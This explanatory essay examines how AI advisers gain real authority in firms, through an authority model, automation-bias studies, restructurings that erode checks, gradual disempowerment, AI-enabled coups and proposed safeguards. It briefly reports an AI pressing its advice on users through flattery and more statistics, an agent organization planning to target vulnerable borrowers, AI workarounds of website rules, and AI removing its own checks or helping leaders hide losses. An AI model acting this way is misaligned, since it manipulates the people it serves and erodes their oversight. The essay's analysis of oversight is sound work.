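The chief executive has the same right to decide in both columns, but the adviser's real authority has roughly tripled.

The firm may still be better off. Let α be the value to the chief executive of the adviser's favourite plan, as a share of the value of her own favourite. Her expected result, before the cost of staying informed, is E + (1 − E)eα. With these figures, she does better after the change if α is above about 0.87. But she needs some independent knowledge to estimate α, and she now has much less.

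A good adviser also gives her less reason to check. In the model, the benefit of a small increase in E is proportional to 1 − αe. If α is 0.9, this factor falls from 0.37 to 0.145 when e rises from 0.7 to 0.95. Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates gain real authority when the boss is overloaded or must decide quickly, and an AI that can write ten plans a week could easily overload her.

The model assumes that the boss and the subordinate each learn everything or nothing, and that whether one learns doesn't depend on whether the other does. The second assumption is unrealistic if a chief executive gets her information from the AI. The model also assumes that the subordinate's favourite plan is never so bad that the boss would do better to reject it unseen. Some of the paper's other results depend on the subordinate working harder when he expects to get his way, which may not apply to an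 AI. Finally, the model assumes that the boss knows when she doesn't know enough, which experiments give good reason to doubt.

### Do people catch wrong advice?

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and they let participants decline any question. In the first of five experiments, people declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult one. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying 10 cents for a right answer and charging 10 cents for a wrong one raised the share of correct answers with AI to only 17%. A board has far more at stake and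 can ask for evidence, so it should do better than these participants did.

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they soon find out that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant, which argued for the right or the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed assistants with a good record 67% of the time and those with a bad record 21%. Without this feedback, an assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. A restructuring can take a year or more to show results, so five rounds of feedback might take five years.

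Showing people more of the AI's analysis doesn't necessarily help. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. When the assessments agreed, the people who saw them followed the advice more often, although the AI was no more accurate in those cases. Seeing the assessments disagree made no difference to people's decisions. A board could likewise trust a plan too much because several AI agents agreed on it.

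Expertise helps people reject wrong advice, but experts still sometimes follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product's would be, and no patient depended on the answers.

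Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could choose to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given ChatGPT answers with errors planted in three of the six cases reasoned less accurately than doctors given answers without planted errors. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show how much the course helped.

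An AI may also make its advice harder to check. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who used GPT-4 to choose a clothing brand for investment. When they questioned its choice, GPT-4 kept its recommendation and offered more supporting statistics, then apologies and flattery. Newer models may back down more easily, but an AI that backs down whenever an executive objects would be no better as an adviser.

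People also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both members of the public and people at the US Military Academy at West Point rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 76% on difficult diagnoses with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 firms in which managers who more often made exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations had worse hires on average. A firm therefore has to judge its oversight by whether people overrule the right plans, not by how often they overrule the AI.

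Oversight worked better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a trial in which cardiologists usually spotted the AI's invented findings and made fewer errors overall with its help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reliance on wrong advice appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can check its output with little effort, for example by looking at a spot it has marked on an image. If so, managers should be fairly good at catching a wrong head count in a restructuring plan, and worse at seeing that a new reporting line will cause trouble next year. This is a prediction, because none of these experiments used a restructuring plan.

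### Structure decides who checks the next decision

A restructuring determines who will see and judge the results of later decisions, and who can reverse those decisions. Most bad decisions leave in place the people who could correct them. If an insurer sets a price too high, for example, its sales managers see sales fall and can ask for a lower price. But a restructuring can remove those managers or send the sales figures to someone else.

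Suppose an AI recommends merging the insurer's two claims offices. The managers of the two offices used to compare error rates, and each told the chief executive when the other's figures looked odd. The merger saves money, and nobody intends it to weaken oversight. But when the AI proposes automating complaints a year later, there is only one set of figures and nothing to compare it with. If each reorganization reduced the chief executive's chance of knowing enough by a third, four of them would lower it from 0.6 to about 0.12, even though each one might seem too modest to refuse.

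Even an AI that doesn't seek power could recommend removing checks to save money, just as it might recommend closing a half-empty office. Checks cost money every month, but their benefits appear only when something goes wrong.

Restructuring can also become too expensive to reverse. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can stop the project later at some cost. She steps in only if the expected loss is greater than that cost. If a new structure will lose the firm $300,000 and restoring the old one costs $500,000, the firm will keep the new structure even if everyone agrees that it was a mistake. Restoring the old structure becomes more expensive as specialists leave and the firm shuts down old systems. An AI could therefore gain real authority while acting within the same limits.

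### Where future managers would come from

A firm needs people who understand its work well enough to judge an AI's plan, and many of them learned that work in junior jobs. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models what happens to those jobs when AI makes workers more productive. Each firm in the model has a fixed number of tasks. Senior workers complete more tasks than juniors, and juniors who are given tasks have a chance of becoming senior in the next period.

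When productivity jumps, firms need fewer people and stop hiring juniors for a while. Senior workers keep leaving, but too few juniors have trained to replace them. Firms then hire many juniors at once, which later produces a surplus of senior workers. Hiring may rise and fall several times before it settles. People who look for a first job during the freeze become what Friebel and colleagues call a "lost cohort".

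For example, suppose a firm has 100 senior workers and 10% leave each year. If the firm promotes no juniors and hires no seniors from outside, 73 remain after three years and 59 after five. Outside hiring is a poor remedy when much of what senior workers know is specific to the firm. In that version of the model, the freeze also reduces the firm's value.

In the model, if AI only raises productivity, the ratio of juniors to seniors eventually returns to its old level. If AI also helps juniors learn faster, the ratio falls permanently, because the firm needs fewer trainees to replace each senior worker who leaves. Firms rebuild their senior ranks because they need senior workers to complete tasks. If AI did those tasks, firms might have no commercial reason to train anyone, and they might not notice the shortage of senior workers until they needed someone to judge a plan. The model doesn't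 include oversight, so this last possibility is an extrapolation from it.

The evidence on hiring is mixed. Friebel and colleagues cite research that found a 16% fall in early-career hiring in fields exposed to AI. They also cite a Danish study in which firms that adopted AI mainly rearranged tasks instead of cutting staff.

Experienced people may also lose skills they stop using. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. It was the only direct study of skill loss that Sánchez's search found. Managers' judgment could decline in the same way, but that decline would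 be much harder to measure.

### Two wider concerns

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over whole societies in a similarly gradual way. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, organizations have less reason to look after people's interests. Competition also discourages human oversight, because a firm that waits for human approval may lose business to one that doesn't. All this could happen without any AI seizing power, since each step can make sense for the organization that takes it.

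One reply is that people would still own companies and elect governments, and could have their own AI advisers to watch over both. If those advisers served them faithfully, people might get more of what they want while making fewer decisions, as the chief executive does when α is above 0.87. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence in one area, such as the economy, makes it harder to keep influence in others, such as politics. The laws that protect ownership and votes might then weaken.

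Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect control of AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. Firms have a commercial reason to keep that control, because an AI's mistakes can be expensive. Much of this disagreement is therefore about whether firms that keep people informed will lose to firms that don't. Two days of human review add little to a restructuring that takes six months of talks and training. They would matter much more if a rival staffed by AI agents could reorganize in an afternoon.

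*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) raises nearly the opposite concern, that a few people could gain too much control. Leaders who try to seize a state need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI that can do those jobs would remove this obstacle, especially if it is loyal to one leader or if only a small group has access to the most capable systems. Companies have a milder version of the same check. A chief executive who wants to hide losses needs help from accountants and managers, any of whom might refuse, resign or tell a regulator. If AI agents do their work, the chief executive needs only the agents to comply.

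Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, and an AI has no salary to lose by refusing. In Shen and colleagues' lending task, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers, but an AI organization running on the same model wrote a plan to target them. Whether AI acts as a check may therefore depend on how a firm arranges its agents as well as on the model. A company's leader still faces courts, shareholders and customers, though these outsiders often learn of wrongdoing from staff. Staff who can block a fraud can also block a good reorganization, so it may be good for them to lose some of that power.

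The two concerns can call for different safeguards. Giving one chief executive complete control over the AI would reduce the risk that no person is in charge, but it would increase any risk that the chief executive poses.

### Safeguards

A firm can start by reserving some decisions for people. The most important are decisions to change the AI's limits, who inspects its work, and who can switch it off, because a mistake in any of these makes later mistakes harder to correct. People should also decide on dismissals because they are hard to undo. Reserving these decisions prevents an AI from removing its own checks, but it also slows decisions and means people will wrongly reject some good plans.

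Human review can easily become a formality. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* argues that human review means little unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system. A firm could limit how many plans each reviewer handles, and have reviewers write down their own diagnosis before they read the AI's. Mishra and colleagues cite research on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice. It reduces overreliance but takes more effort.

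Trying a new structure in one branch first keeps a mistake from reaching the whole firm. It also gives managers the feedback that people in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed to recognize a bad adviser. But the firm waits longer for any savings, and the first branch's staff bear most of the risk. The experiment in Indian textile mills shows that researchers can measure a change in management at a few plants, but a trial in one branch reveals little about how a new head office would work.

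A firm can also prepare a way back to the old structure. In the earlier example, if preparation cut the cost of returning from $500,000 to $100,000, the firm would reverse the structure that loses $300,000. Preparing would use up some of the savings, because the firm would have to keep old systems running and perhaps pay key people to stay. The firm should test the way back, for example by returning one team to its old arrangement for a week, because a written plan may depend on someone who has left. Google can restore an old rule for scheduling its machines within a day, but there is little comparable evidence about returning groups of people to an old structure.

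Independent reviewers can keep an AI adviser from evaluating its own work. They should work from the original records and outside the AI's chat window, where it can generate counterarguments. The researchers in Walsh's article also recommend separate AI "judges" to criticize the first AI's output, but a judge may miss the same errors as the adviser. Outside reviewers charge fees, need time and see confidential records. The evidence is encouraging for the cardiologists but discouraging for the doctors in Pakistan, so a firm should test its own reviewers, for example by planting a few serious errors in sample plans and counting how many they find.

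Some staff should still be able to run the work without AI. They keep the firm from depending on one system, they can tell the chief executive when a plan looks wrong, and some of them will become the next senior managers. One day a month without AI would take about 5% of their working time, and the firm would also have to hire juniors it may not need for today's output. The colonoscopy study partly supports regular practice, but it didn't test whether practice prevents the loss of skill.

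A fixed record of changes makes it possible to find out who altered the structure and why. Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, proposes one for organizations made up of AI agents. Software outside the agents' control adds every accepted change to a log that no agent can edit or delete. Some agents do the work, others approve changes, and a third group inspects everything but can only raise an alarm or halt a task. Only a person can shut down the whole organization, and the switch works even if the records fail. Approval depends on how far a change reaches and how easily it can be undone:

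| Change | Who approves it | What the organization must have |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, small and reversible | An agent, under a rule set in advance | Automatic reversal |
| Significant but reversible | A reviewing agent | Logged evidence and a plan for reversal |
| Far-reaching or hard to reverse | A reviewing agent and a second, independent check, or a person | A saved earlier state and a decision that people can see |
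| Emergency | A designated agent or person, within set limits | An immediate record and a later review |

In a company of people, any plan with dismissals would fall into the third row. The log could restore everyone's earlier duties and access rights, but it couldn't bring back an employee who has left. The log also takes up storage, may expose sensitive information and adds work for reviewers. Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests, which show that the design can work but not that it outperforms others. *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (Stoller, 2026) describes a related idea from Paul Cheek of MIT, who wants a constantly updated chart of which people and AI agents can use each system, spend from each budget and have a say in each project. He hasn't yet found a company that has one.

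Developers can also build some deference to people into the AI. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These rules are meant to prevent conduct like Claude's workarounds on real websites. But they can leave work unfinished, which can be serious in a restructuring. If an AI stops halfway through moving staff between departments, some of them may have no manager, so the plan needs safe stopping points.

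There is no evidence yet of how well the code works, because Microsoft had not used the draft in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The protection would also depend on who gives the orders. An AI that always gave way to the chief executive would be easy to stop, but it would also hide losses if the chief executive told it to, which a human accountant might refuse to do.
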